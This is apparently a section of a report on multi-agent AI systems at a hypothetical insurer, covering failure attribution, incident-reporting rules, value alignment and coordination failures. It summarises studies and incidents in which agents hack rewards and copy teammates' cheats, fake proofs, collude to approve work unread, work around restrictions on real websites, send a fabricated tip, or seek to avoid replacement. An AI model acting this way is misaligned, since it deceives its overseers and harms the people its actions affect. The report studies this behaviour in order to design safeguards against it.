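High scores can also come from a quirk in the labels. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that, for single agents, always naming the last step without reading the log was right 67% to 96% of the time. An insurer that buys an attribution tool should ask how much better the tool does than such a rule, and test it on the insurer's own past failures.

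A tool that finds the right step about half the time can still save work if investigators treat its answer as a suggestion and test it by rerunning the system. It may be more useful for spotting patterns across failures. Zhang and colleagues found that even the weak methods of 2025 correctly identified which of Magentic-One's agents made the most decisive errors overall.

The insurer can also make its logs easier to analyse by grouping consecutive steps by the same agent, without changing their content. When Bakish and colleagues tested this with Claude Sonnet 4, grouping alone raised the share of correctly identified steps from 20.6% to 48.4%. With the newer Claude Opus 5, the share rose only from 46.4% to 48.8%, so the benefit may shrink further as models improve.

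Luo and colleagues start from the final result and work backwards through handoffs and repeated values such as numbers and names. Across two collections of failures and two models, their method was 1.8 to 3.3 percentage points more accurate than the best rival and used 66% to 90% fewer tokens. A person can do the same with claim 5206 by following the figure of €310 from the payment back through the proposal and the assessment form to the claim record. Comparing the form with the record shows that the form lacks the note.

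### When no single step was decisive

Suppose the program that guards the reserve is down for maintenance, and the insurer lets the payment agents continue without it. The reserve is 10 thousand euros, and each agent pays 3 thousand towards valid, approved claims. These are the numbers from the threshold model of the bank's payment limit, but here the question is who caused the overspending.

Lawyers often begin with the "but for" test, which asks whether the harm would have happened but for a particular act.

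| Payment agents | Total paid | Total without any one agent | Result of the "but for" test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 9 | Without any one of them, there is no overspending, so each is a cause. |
| 5 | 15 | 12 | Without any one of them, there is still overspending, so none is a cause. |

The fifth agent makes the overspending worse, but the other four are cleared of blame because of its payments, and it is cleared because of theirs. It can't be right that no agent is to blame, because the overspending consists entirely of the agents' payments.

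The definition of a decisive error doesn't solve the problem because it applies only to mistakes, and paying a valid, approved claim isn't a mistake in itself. If investigators counted the payments as mistakes anyway, with four agents they would have to choose the earliest payment as the decisive error, even though the reserve was full at the time. With five agents, they would find no decisive error.

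One answer is to treat the agents as jointly responsible. Legal scholars developed a test for cases such as two fires that merge and burn down a house, when either alone would have destroyed it. Under this test, an act is a cause if it is a necessary part of some group of acts that was enough to produce the harm. Any four of the five payment agents together pay 12, which is enough to overspend the reserve. Without one of those four, the total is 9, which is not enough, so each member is necessary to its group. All five agents are therefore causes, just as all four are when there are only four.

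Investigators can then divide the overspending among the agents. Four agents overspend by 2, or 0.5 each, and five overspend by 5, or 1 each. If the agents had paid different amounts, the insurer could divide the overspending in proportion to what each paid. But dividing responsibility among copies of the same software achieves little, because an agent can't repay the money or face a penalty, and engineers would fix every copy in the same way.

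A rule made in advance is more useful. Suppose the insurer requires a program to set money aside before each payment goes out, and makes the head of payments responsible for enforcing this. Every payment during the maintenance broke that rule, whether there were four agents or five. The head of payments has to answer for the breach, even though no single payment was decisive. The rule would also help identify near misses. With three agents, the total would have been 9 and caused no loss, but the payments would still have broken the rule.

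Rules have limits too, because the insurer can't fairly hold someone to a rule it wrote after the event, and breaking a rule doesn't always cause harm. Investigators can deal with the second problem by applying the "but for" test to decisions about the system as well as to the agents' steps. If the insurer had waited until the program was running again, the program would have blocked the fourth payment and the total would have stopped at 9, with either four or five agents. The decision to continue without the program was therefore a cause in both cases. Investigators can discover this only if the log records who switched the program off and who allowed payments to continue. Who has to pay for the harm is a separate question, and it is harder to answer when the agents belong to different organisations.

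Failures without a decisive step may be common. Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failed runs in which an agent served simulated airline and shop customers. They could confirm a step that made success impossible in only 66 runs (11%), with a rate of nearly 40% for the airline tasks and about 2% for the shop tasks. In most of the other runs, the agent stopped or handed over the task while success was still possible. Each run involved a single agent, so the figures don't measure how often several agents cause harm jointly.

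People also disagree about what caused a failure. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently marked the steps they considered responsible in 289 runs. They disagreed on the responsible step in up to about 60% of cases. Some disagreements came from different ideas of a good strategy. For example, one expert might expect an agent to search the web first, while another would accept starting with code.

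In and colleagues conclude that attribution tools score low partly because the tests accept only one answer. They suggest ranking possible causes by how many reviewers choose them, and recording each reviewer's reasons. That would suit an internal review, in which engineers can fix several weaknesses at once. A customer who wants to know why the insurer refused her claim needs a clearer answer, which is another reason to set rules in advance.

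### From cause to explanation

Principle 7 doesn't specify who should be able to find out the cause, so the insurer has to decide what to tell different people. Its engineers need the step, the versions and the result of the reruns. The customer would have no use for a full log, but she needs to know that the insurer overlooked her neighbour's contribution, what the correct amount is and how she can object.

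The investigation should also cover other people the same fault affected. If version 6 of the handoff program processed 900 claims and dropped notes from 37 of them, the insurer has to reopen all 37. Some of those customers may have lost money; one might have written a long note explaining that a second room had flooded too. They may never complain, since they don't know their notes disappeared.

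### Reporting serious incidents under the EU AI Act

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. Such incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A provider must report once it establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It generally has up to 15 days after becoming aware of the incident, and less time for deaths and disruption to critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate, and must inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes.

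Because a reasonable likelihood is enough, the provider doesn't have to find the decisive step before it reports. This makes the duty workable for multi-agent systems, where finding that step could take months.

Article 73 is in the same chapter as Article 72, which covers monitoring after release, and the same timing appears to apply to it. It still starts on 2 August 2026, but it will have little practical effect until the high-risk rules begin to apply in December 2027. Even then, the hypothetical insurer would probably not have to report under Article 73.

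In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (January 2026), Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz criticized the European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 for assuming that one system causes an incident through one event. They described two cases in which no single event caused the harm. In Germany's fuel market, prices rose after pricing programs began reacting to one another, although nobody had arranged it. In a cyberattack, the attackers divided the work into tasks that each looked harmless. The draft guidance also gave users, researchers and whistleblowers no structured way to report incidents.

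The criticism matters much more when several providers' systems interact than when one company treats all its agents as one system. The single company can report the whole system's failure without deciding which agent was to blame. But if the five payment agents belonged to five companies, each company could truthfully say that the overspending would have happened without its agent, and conclude that it had nothing to report. Guidance could prevent this by making an incident reportable for every provider whose system contributed to it, even if the incident would have happened without that system.

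### The American practices of October 2026

In the United States, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) published ten key practices for handling AI incidents on 16 October 2026. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* explains that "super intelligence", which appears in the publication's title, is the Trump administration's term for AI. The practices are voluntary and mainly address organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but they can also apply to deployers.

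The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting, and several of them concern evidence. As the National Law Review describes them, an organisation should keep tamper-resistant, time-stamped logs detailed enough to reconstruct what an agent did, including its tool calls and written reasoning. It should also preserve the model itself, the environment the agent worked in and any actions the software refused. An insurer that rents its model can't preserve it, so it would need a contract requiring the supplier to do so.

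Both people and models from outside the agent's family should verify the key facts. Investigators should then find out whether similar agents took part or have the same weakness. Before restarting, the organisation can replay the incident to confirm that its improved controls would have caught it. It should notify everyone whose systems the agent affected, and share timelines and transcripts with the people handling the incident there.

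The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. Unauthorised financial transactions are one of their examples. An action doesn't count as uninstructed if an attacker caused it, for instance by hiding an instruction in a document.

Most of the insurer's failures would fall outside this definition. In the fence claim, every agent followed its instructions. The payment agents that overspent the reserve were paying approved claims, and a payment that followed a hidden instruction in a customer's letter would count as instructed. The definition would cover a payment agent that bypassed the reserve program on its own. The insurer can use the practices on evidence and recovery, but it needs a broader definition of an incident, such as any event in which the system wrongly pays or refuses a claim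 because of a fault that could affect other claims.

TechRadar adds that the practices list four layers to monitor (the model, the software around it, the computer and the network) but omit the credentials an agent uses to act on other systems. NIST may address part of this gap. MeriTalk reports that the agency plans to write guidance on incidents involving autonomous agents and to study how logging and tracing should change for AI.

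### Agents on real websites

On 9 October 2026, a week before the practices appeared, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

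A Claude model sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and TechRadar reports that nobody detected it for 72 days. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after one of its agents breached a government system, and Google took about four months to confirm that Gemini had breached three companies.

Most of these cases involved one agent and a website, so they offer little evidence about how to trace a cause through several agents. But they show how late an investigation can begin, even at companies that build the models and keep detailed records of what they do.

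The delays also affect how long an organisation should keep its logs. TechRadar gives 90 days as a typical period. If an organisation deleted its logs after 90 days and received notice on the day the false tip came to light, it would have had 18 days left to save the evidence. After an 84-day delay it would have had six days, and after four months the logs from the day of the breach would already have been gone.

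## Keeping the whole system aligned with human values

A system can stay within its reserve, record every step and still treat people badly. When the insurer's agents hold honest claims and then close them, the log shows two agents working as intended. Principle 10 is meant to prevent this kind of failure, but it doesn't define alignment with human values for a group of agents.

### What alignment means for a group of agents

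It can mean at least three things:

- *Each agent follows its instructions.* A developer can check this one agent at a time.
- *The joint result serves the principals.* At the insurer, this means that what the agents do together achieves what the company wants.
- *The joint result respects people outside the system.* Customers don't instruct the agents, but they have to live with the decisions.

The agents that hold and close honest claims follow their instructions. Closing valid claims saves the insurer money this year but drives customers away and may attract a regulator. Whether this serves the insurer depends on its aims, but the customers lose either way. Principle 10 refers to human values, not the wishes of the system's owner, so developers need to check more than the instructions and the profits to meet it.

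*The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (Carichon, Khandelwal et al., 2025) similarly distinguishes between alignment with a task, with users' preferences and with human values. In its example, agents for a charity, two governments and a logistics company arrange medical aid after an earthquake. All four parties want the aid to arrive, but the charity wants it to go where the need is greatest, each government puts its own citizens first, and the company wants to keep costs down. The agents could cooperate perfectly on delivery and still send the aid to the wrong people.

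A single company's aims can also conflict. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 20 of every 1,000 claims are false and the insurer can choose how readily its fraud-check agent holds a claim for staff to review.

| Setting | Claims held | False claims held | Honest claims held | False claims paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Medium | 60 | 15 | 45 | 5 |
| Strict | 150 | 18 | 132 | 2 |

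Moving from medium to strict stops three more false claims but delays 87 more honest customers. If no claim exceeds €400, the change saves at most €1,200. A fraud manager might still choose strict, and a manager whose target is speed would choose loose. A more accurate fraud-check agent would reduce this conflict, but only a perfect one would end it, so someone has to decide how much delay for honest customers is acceptable.

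### Turning values into requirements

IEEE 7000, a 2021 standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, describes a process for making such decisions during design. Developers explore how people will use a system and whom it will affect, identify and rank the values at stake, and turn them into requirements they can trace through the design. The standard doesn't prescribe the values, and following it doesn't prove that the finished system is ethical. It also predates teams of language-model agents, so developers of these teams also need to decide which agent, or which part of the surrounding software, will carry out each requirement.

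The insurer starts by listing the people affected. Besides claimants, they include customers who never claim but pay for fraud through their premiums, repair firms waiting for their money, and the staff who review held claims. Some, such as customers who write poor English, are easy to miss because they don't appear in the data as a group.

It then collects the values that matter to these people. *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Zeng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts values into three levels. The macro level contains universal ethics, the meso level contains the values of a country, culture or industry, and the micro level contains those of a particular organisation. Higher levels constrain lower ones, so the insurer's wish for quick decisions can't override a national rule against discrimination. The paper leaves out the values of individuals, which is a serious gap for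 a claims system. A customer who can't live at home may care most about speed, while another may want time to collect evidence.

Next, the insurer writes each value as a requirement, ranks the requirements and decides how to carry out and test each one.

| Rank | Value | Requirement | What carries it out | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A fair hearing | No claim is refused or closed until the customer has had 14 days to answer the insurer's reason. | Claims software | Testers try to close claims early by every route the agents have. |
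| 2 | Equal treatment | Rewriting a letter in poor English changes the decision at most 2 percentage points more often than processing the same letter twice. | Intake and assessment agents | Testers run 2,000 pairs of letters through the whole system. |
| 3 | Protection from fraud | The system stops at least three-quarters of false claims. | Fraud-check agent and reviewers | Testers plant false claims. |
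| 4 | Speed | At least 90% of claims receive a decision within a day. | Orchestrator | The insurer measures it daily. |

The equal-treatment requirement includes a comparison with processing the same letter twice because agents sometimes change their decision even when the letter hasn't changed. If identical letters get different decisions in 2% of pairs and rewritten letters get them in 7%, the language accounts for about five percentage points. The test has to cover the whole system, since the intake agent might lose a detail from a badly written letter before a fair assessment agent sees the record.

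The ranking needs thresholds because otherwise any improvement in equal treatment, however small, would justify any increase in fraud. Once the insurer meets the threshold for one requirement, it moves on to the next. Of the three fraud settings, only medium stops enough false claims while still letting the insurer decide enough claims within a day. If a storm makes it impossible to meet all four requirements, the insurer gives up speed first.

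Turning every value into points and adding them up would be riskier. Suppose the orchestrator earns one point for each claim it closes and loses five for each honest claim it closes wrongly. If it closes 100 held claims, 15 of them honest, it earns 100 − 75 = 25 points, so the scoring favours closing them all. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, propose treating the mandatory requirements as limits instead. In their notation, *U*(*τ*) is the usefulness of a run *τ*, *m<sub>j</sub>*(*τ*) measures how well the run respects constraint *j*, and *ε<sub>j</sub>* is the minimum acceptable level:

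maximise *U*(*τ*) subject to *m<sub>j</sub>*(*τ*) ≥ *ε<sub>j</sub>* for every *j*

A run that wrongly closes honest claims then doesn't count as a candidate, however many points it earns.

### Building values into the structure

Exact rules, such as the 14 days for a reply, belong in ordinary software. Equal treatment depends on judgement, so the agents have to provide it, but the way a developer connects them can help. Pesare, Hose and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Preserving Architectures for Agentic AI Systems*, describe an arrangement for each of three values:

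- *Privacy.* Agents for different kinds of data never communicate directly. Each sends a coordinator only what the task needs, in the least detailed form that will do. The insurer's intake agent could report "urgent: yes" and leave out the illness that makes the claim urgent.
- *Pluralism.* Agents that represent different viewpoints discuss a question without a coordinator. If they can't agree, a person sees the remaining disagreement and decides.
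- *Fairness.* An agent first writes a plan without acting on it. Specialised guard agents then check the plan for particular biases, and a person decides if they can't correct a problem.

Pesare and colleagues illustrate each design with an invented scenario instead of testing it in an experiment, and they leave the metrics for measuring the designs' success to future work. In the fairness scenario, a system ranks a man above a better-qualified woman, a guard agent notices, and a recruiter corrects the ranking. This explains how the design should work, but the guard's success is part of the invented scenario, so it isn't evidence that a real guard would notice the bias. A real guard agent that runs on the same model as the agent it checks could share that agent's bias.

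The designs may also interfere with one another. A guard may need data on customers' ethnicity to check whether the system treats them equally, but the privacy design would withhold that data. Pesare and colleagues plan to study such combinations later. Until then, the insurer can use the designs but must produce its own evidence that they work.

### Treating agents as employees with their own aims

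Economists have long studied the principal-agent problem, which is how to get an agent to act on a principal's behalf when the agent knows more and may want something different. They call anyone who delegates a principal, so the orchestrator would be the payment agents' principal, although only the insurer is a principal in the sense used elsewhere in this report.

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) argues that multi-agent systems meet both conditions for a principal-agent problem. The first is that agents have private information, because each works from its own context and an orchestrator that read everything would gain little by delegating. The second is that their goals can conflict with the principal's. Experiments have found models pursuing aims that nobody gave them, such as avoiding replacement. The result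 is *agency loss*, the gap between what the principal wanted and what it gets.

Economists distinguish two causes of agency loss. In *adverse selection*, the agent hides its traits before it gets the job, as a model would if it behaved well only until the insurer released it. In *moral hazard*, the agent hides what it does afterwards, as when an assessment agent skips the photographs but reports that it examined them.

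Rauba and colleagues illustrate the remedy with a gold mine. A find is worth $2,000 to the owner and a failure $500. Hard work raises the chance of a find from one-third to two-thirds, but the owner can't see how hard the miner works. A fixed wage gives the miner no reason to work hard, so the owner does best to pay nothing, for an expected return of 1/3 × 2,000 + 2/3 × 500 = $1,000. A $100 bonus for each find is enough to make hard work worthwhile for the miner. The owner then expects 2/3 × (2,000 − 100) + 1/3 × 500, or about $1,433.

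The insurer can apply the same idea by choosing the version of the assessment agent that most often decides correctly on claims with known answers. If it instead chose the version that finished the most claims, it would favour one that skips the photographs. Rauba and colleagues also suggest starting an audit when an agent's output looks unusual.

Economic models are often criticised for assuming rational actors. Rauba and colleagues reply that this assumption suits language models better than people because developers train the models to optimise an objective. But a model trained on an objective doesn't necessarily pursue it in use. A bonus also has no effect on a deployed model that doesn't learn from it. Incentives can affect a model's behaviour through training or through the choice of which version to keep, and an insurer that rents its model may control only which version it keeps.

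Monitoring has its own agency problem because the monitor in a chain of agents is often another agent, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out. The paper also estimates that the principal's intent is lost along a chain in the same way that errors build up. If each handoff loses 3% of the intent, a chain of five loses 14% and a chain of ten loses 26%. The formula assumes that intent is lost evenly, but a real handoff may preserve nearly everything except an essential condition.

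Many failures also involve no conflict of aims. The handoff program that dropped the note about the neighbour's insurance, for example, had no goal of its own. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) treats principal-agent theory and research on multi-agent systems as covering different parts of the problem: the theory explains why delegation leads to losses, and the research describes how agents with shared tasks, tools or memory fail to coordinate. The insurer can use the theory to design its audits and scores, but it still needs the hazard analysis.

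### Combining the preferences of different people

Principal-agent theory assumes that the principal knows what it wants, so it offers little help when the people affected want different things. Social choice theory studies rules, such as voting methods, for combining people's preferences into one decision. The main argument for using it is that every system already contains such a rule. Engineers who write the instruction "hold unusual claims" have weighed some customers' interests against others', probably without noticing. An explicit rule lets people see how those interests are weighed and object to it.

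Carichon and colleagues consider combining preferences one of the core unsolved problems of alignment. The insurer could run into the oldest difficulty if it asked three equally large groups of customers to rank three ways of handling claims. Under "quick", agents decide every claim within a day and refuse those they can't classify. Under "reviewed", staff look at every doubtful claim, which raises premiums. Under "strict", agents demand extra documents from everyone, which keeps premiums lowest.

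| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers with ordinary claims | Quick | Reviewed | Strict |
| Customers with unusual claims | Reviewed | Strict | Quick |
| Customers who rarely claim | Strict | Quick | Reviewed |

Two of the three groups prefer quick to reviewed, two prefer reviewed to strict, and two prefer strict to quick. Each policy therefore loses a majority vote to one of the others, and whoever sets the order of the votes can determine the winner. Awarding two points for a first choice and one for a second gives every policy three points. Carichon and colleagues suggest looking for Pareto-optimal solutions, in which nobody can gain without someone else losing. All three policies are Pareto-optimal, so this criterion doesn't help choose between them.

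In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that a better voting rule can't remove the difficulty altogether. With three or more options, no method of combining rankings can always produce a consistent order while also respecting unanimous preferences, comparing any two options only by how people rank those two, and giving no one person complete control. Defenders of social choice can reply that the directors face the same conflict when they decide alone. The theorem rules out a perfect method, but some methods can still be better than others.

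A greater danger is that a majority will vote away the interests of a minority. If 95% of customers never make an unusual claim, most of them may accept a policy that refuses such claims. The insurer should therefore exempt a few requirements from the vote, such as the right to a fair hearing.

It should also ask real customers. In the pluralism design of Pesare and colleagues, agents represent the different viewpoints, but customers with unusual claims haven't chosen the agent that speaks for them and may not recognise its opinions as their own. Agents also tend to give way to one another when they discuss a question, which would defeat the purpose of having several viewpoints.

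### How cheating spreads

Even if the requirements are right and every agent follows them in tests, agents can behave differently once they see what others do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 preregistered experiments, whose designs and predictions were fixed in advance. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it worked in.

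Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, so correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade tricks such as writing code that recognises the test and returns the expected answer. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or stop and report the fault. In the team experiments, agents could also open a record of their teammates' code, usually labelled "accepted" or "rejected".

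The share of agents that cheated rose from 7% when they worked alone to 33% in the first round of teamwork, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the increase to a sentence telling agents that code was accepted if it passed the visible tests. Thirty of 68 single agents cheated when shown this sentence, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who saw an empty record without it.

When the record contained a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. The effect also carried over to a new problem with an empty record. In the same conversation, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

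Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent in each network cheated in every round. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Part of this gap may be because certain problems were easier to cheat on, which would affect an agent and its neighbours alike. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so cheating did not always spread.

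About four-fifths of the agents, including all those that produced the 94% figure and the network results, ran on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Other models differed a great deal. A single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% with GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% with GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Claude models aren't immune, though. Vaid cites another study in which the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

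The experiments compared several safeguards. The results below are for GPT-5.6 Luna.

| Safeguard | Cheated without it | Cheated with it |
|---|---|---|
| A line in the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 96% | 68% |
| An honest agent's note in the record, above its own code | 96% | 93% |
| An honest agent's warning in the team chat, when the cheat had no label | 64% | 21% |
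| Two such warnings in a team of six others | 76% | 3% |
| Warnings from honest agents in the networks | 30% | 12% |

Warnings worked much less well when a cheat was labelled as accepted in the record. After the same warning, 82% of agents copied a cheat with that label, while 20% copied an unlabelled one. An AI reviewer that read the code approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat in the record copied it. Detecting a cheat is therefore not enough to prevent copying if other agents can still read how it was done.

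Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and getting warnings to the team before it is accepted. The experiments didn't include hidden tests or the removal of rejected cheats from the record. The insurer could easily do both. Its assessment agents don't need to see one another's rejected proposals, and it could add past decisions to their shared notes only after an audit. Otherwise, a claim that passes the final check without the required photographs becomes an example for the next agent to follow.

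All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems, and most of the experiments began with a planted cheat. But cheating has also started and spread without being planted. Kumari (2026), in *Can AI agents police each other?*, describes a Google DeepMind study in which 100 agents worked on 71 mathematical problems. One agent found that it could redefine symbols to make a difficult statement trivial to prove. The system automatically added accepted proofs to a shared library, where other agents learned the trick.

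Some agents checked the false proofs, warned others and filed complaints. The Indian Express' *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?* reports that the researchers advise giving agents monitored communication channels, because agents without any may set up hidden ones. Vaid notes that the agents that raised the alarm could not stop the cheating. If the insurer lets its agents report problems, each report should pause the affected claims until a person has read it.

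Evidence from real incidents is less clear. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes bad behaviour that seemed to spread among OpenAI agents through a message board, but the agents that found the board had probably already started looking for ways to cheat.

Agents that check each other can also drift into breaking a rule together. Rzeczpospolita's *Boty wchodzą ze sobą w zmowę* describes an experiment in which Xinrui Shi, Yanzhe Zhang and Diyi Yang had pairs of agents review each other's work over a series of ten tasks. The rules allowed an agent to approve work only after reading its partner's full log. The logs averaged 5,289 characters, but messages could total no more than 1,000 characters per turn. Agents earned points for correct verdicts, and most of the work was correct. In 94% of the series, pairs ended up approving work without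 reading the full log.

The researchers had made the rule impossible to follow without giving up the reward. The insurer could do the same by accident if it required the fraud-check agent to inspect every photograph but the software couldn't open large files. The insurer should test whether agents can follow each rule, and let them pass a claim to a person when they can't.

### Agreeing with the group or the customer

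Agents can also abandon a correct judgement without being rewarded for it. In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, Weng, Chen and Wang (2025) asked models multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after six other agents had answered. Their conformity rate is the share of questions that a model got right alone but wrong in the group. Across the largest models from five families, the rate averaged 23.5% when the other agents gave a wrong answer. It rose to 31.3% when those agents had also been right in earlier rounds, which gave the model reason to trust them.

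The highest rate, 47.2%, came when the others had been wrong in earlier rounds and then gave the right answer. The models rejected that answer even though they had chosen it when working alone. This is also a failure of independent judgement, though not conformity in the everyday sense. At the insurer, an assessment agent that has seen several false warnings from the fraud-check agent might ignore a correct one.

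Larger models were generally more independent. Of the questions each Qwen2 model answered correctly alone, the 7-billion-parameter version also answered 19.6% correctly in both settings with earlier rounds, and the 72-billion-parameter version 57.6%. The models are now old, and Weng and colleagues describe their remedies, stronger personas and a prompt to reflect, as preliminary.

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. In *Too Polite to Disagree* (2026), Kasprova, Parulekar and colleagues studied how it spreads among six small open models. A user asserted a wrong answer, and the models discussed over several rounds whether it was correct. Without help, they became less accurate as the discussion went on.

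The researchers then told each model how sycophantic the others were. They had measured this beforehand by counting how often each model accepted a user's answer that differed from the one it gave when asked neutrally. With these rankings, the majority's accuracy rose by 10.5 percentage points. The method doesn't require anyone to know the right answer, so the insurer could use it on questions of judgement. But it would be simpler to give the assessment agent only the facts, without the customer's assertion that "the policy clearly covers this".

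Training individual models better may not remove these weaknesses. In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo found that pressure from other agents turned correct answers into wrong ones at rates of 44% to 98%. Models showed the same pattern before alignment training, and that training reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

### How rules weaken as agents pass work on

A rule can also get lost as agents summarise it for each other. For example, an orchestrator might receive the instruction "do not pay until the customer has confirmed the new account" and summarise it for another agent as "customer to confirm new account". That agent might then write "new account on file". Each version sounds reasonable, but an agent that reads only the last one has no reason to hold the payment.

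Li and colleagues call this *constraint drift*. A rule constrains an agent only if it is available when the agent acts, applies to the authority the agent is using, and lets software check the action and investigators reconstruct it later. *MasDrift* (2026), a benchmark for constraint drift, labels a rule at each handoff as preserved, weakened or absent. It involves no attackers or malicious agents, so any failure comes from ordinary delegation and rewording.

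In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026), agents that received the original statement of what was blocked kept every rule and took no forbidden action. After a message had been shortened several times, 97.2% of the rules no longer worked as conditions, and agents took forbidden actions in 31.9% of cases. When the message deferred the question of who was responsible for a rule, fewer rules stopped working as conditions (76.7%), but agents took forbidden actions in 60.8% of cases. In one example, an expired exception became a precedent for going ahead.

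Developers should therefore pass the original rule along with the task, unchanged, in its own field. Li and colleagues propose giving each rule a signed record with a version, a scope and an expiry date. Software would check the current rules before any critical action instead of relying on an agent's memory of them.

They tested part of this idea on 4,979 recorded runs from health care, finance, law and business. The table shows how often private information leaked through each channel.

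| Protection | Final answer | Messages between agents | Shared memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2% | 68.8% | 46.7% |
| Filter on the final answer | 2.9% | 68.8% | 46.7% |
| Check on every transfer | 2.9% | 3.3% | 2.7% |

A tester who looked only at final answers would conclude that the filter had nearly solved the problem. Li and colleagues applied the checks to old recordings, so the results don't show how agents would have responded to missing information. They also didn't test the parts of their proposal that deal with delegated authority. In a further comparison, the strictest policy let no private information through, but it also removed all the information that agents were allowed to share from the final answers. A policy that distinguished between types of information kept all the permitted content but leaked forbidden information in 1.7% of runs.

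### Do aligned agents make an aligned system?

A developer might argue that a system is aligned because all its agents are. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Tests show that each agent acts on the right values when it works alone.
2. Each agent acts the same way when it works with others.
3. Every rule reaches the agents that have to apply it.
4. If every agent acts well, the joint result is good.

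The evidence for how an agent behaves alone can be strong, although it is weaker when the model suspects it is being tested. The assumption that agents behave the same way around other agents is false for many models. In Vaid's experiments, the same model with the same rule went from rarely cheating to nearly always cheating when what it could read changed. Developers also can't assume that rules survive handoffs between agents, but this is the easiest assumption to make true, because software can pass on a rule without rewording it.

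Good agents do not guarantee a good result, even when the other premises hold. In the threshold model, each agent made a modest improvement, but together they caused the bank to reject every payment. Another example is the agents that hold honest claims and then close them.

A defender could reply that an agent that copies another agent's cheating was never aligned, because an aligned agent keeps to its values whatever other agents do and considers the joint result. That makes the argument more plausible, but it also means that testing an agent alone can't establish that it is aligned. Even such an agent would need to know what the others were doing, and it may lack that information under least privilege.

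The alignment of individual agents still matters. A team of agents that behaved as Claude Opus 5.5 did in Vaid's experiments would have reported the faulty test instead of copying the cheat. The surrounding software can enforce exact limits, but it can't compensate for an assessment agent that reads customers' letters unfairly.

### Are human values too contested for an engineering duty?

People disagree about values, and Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that no unified framework exists because cultures and uses differ. A critic could conclude that engineers can't have a duty to align a system with "human values", since nobody can say when that duty has been met. Companies could then choose whichever values suited them and call the result aligned.

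As with the other two principles, developers can answer this objection by working from narrower requirements. People who disagree about fairness in general can agree that an insurer shouldn't close a claim while the customer is waiting for an answer, and a tester can check whether it does. Li and colleagues reason similarly about instructions such as "be careful with this data". They would turn a rule into an exact condition only where the rule determines whether a critical action may go ahead, and would leave the rest to written policy and human review.

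A system can meet every narrow requirement and still treat people badly in ways the requirements don't cover. The insurer's agents might give every customer 14 days to reply but send letters that few customers understand. Complaints, appeals and interviews with customers can reveal such gaps, so the insurer should review its requirements regularly.

Choosing the requirements also involves a judgment about values. An insurer could leave out the test for poor English, pass all the others and claim success. Publishing the list, the ranking and the reasons would at least let customers and regulators see what is missing. A developer can't prove that a system is aligned with human values in general, but it can state which values it has tried to protect, who chose them and how often the system violates them.

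## Duties when agents belong to different organisations

So far, the insurer could read every agent's log, test all the agents together and switch any of them off. It loses much of that control when its agents deal with agents that someone else runs. Suppose it now sends repair jobs to outside firms through an online platform, where each firm's agent accepts jobs, books tradespeople and reports progress. Some customers have also begun to file claims through personal agents that the insurer knows nothing about.

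### A repair firm's agent under agreed rules

A pipe bursts in a customer's kitchen. The repair firm's agent reports the job as "made safe", which the firm uses to mean that a plumber has turned off the water until the repair can start. The insurer's orchestrator interprets it as meaning that the kitchen is safe to use, and tells the customer she can turn the water back on. The water ruins her floor and furniture, which cost €6,000 to replace.

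Misreadings like this are more likely between organisations, because their agents may not have been designed to work together or tested together. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a buyer's agent and a supplier's agent share a coffee order with the date 03-07-2026 and the quantity 18. The buyer's agent expects 18 bags on 7 March, while the supplier's agent plans to send 18 crates on 3 July. A structured handoff doesn't prevent this, since every field has a valid entry.

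The table shows how much control the insurer keeps in each setting.

| | Its own agents | The repair firm's agent, under agreed rules | A claimant's unknown agent |
|---|---|---|---|
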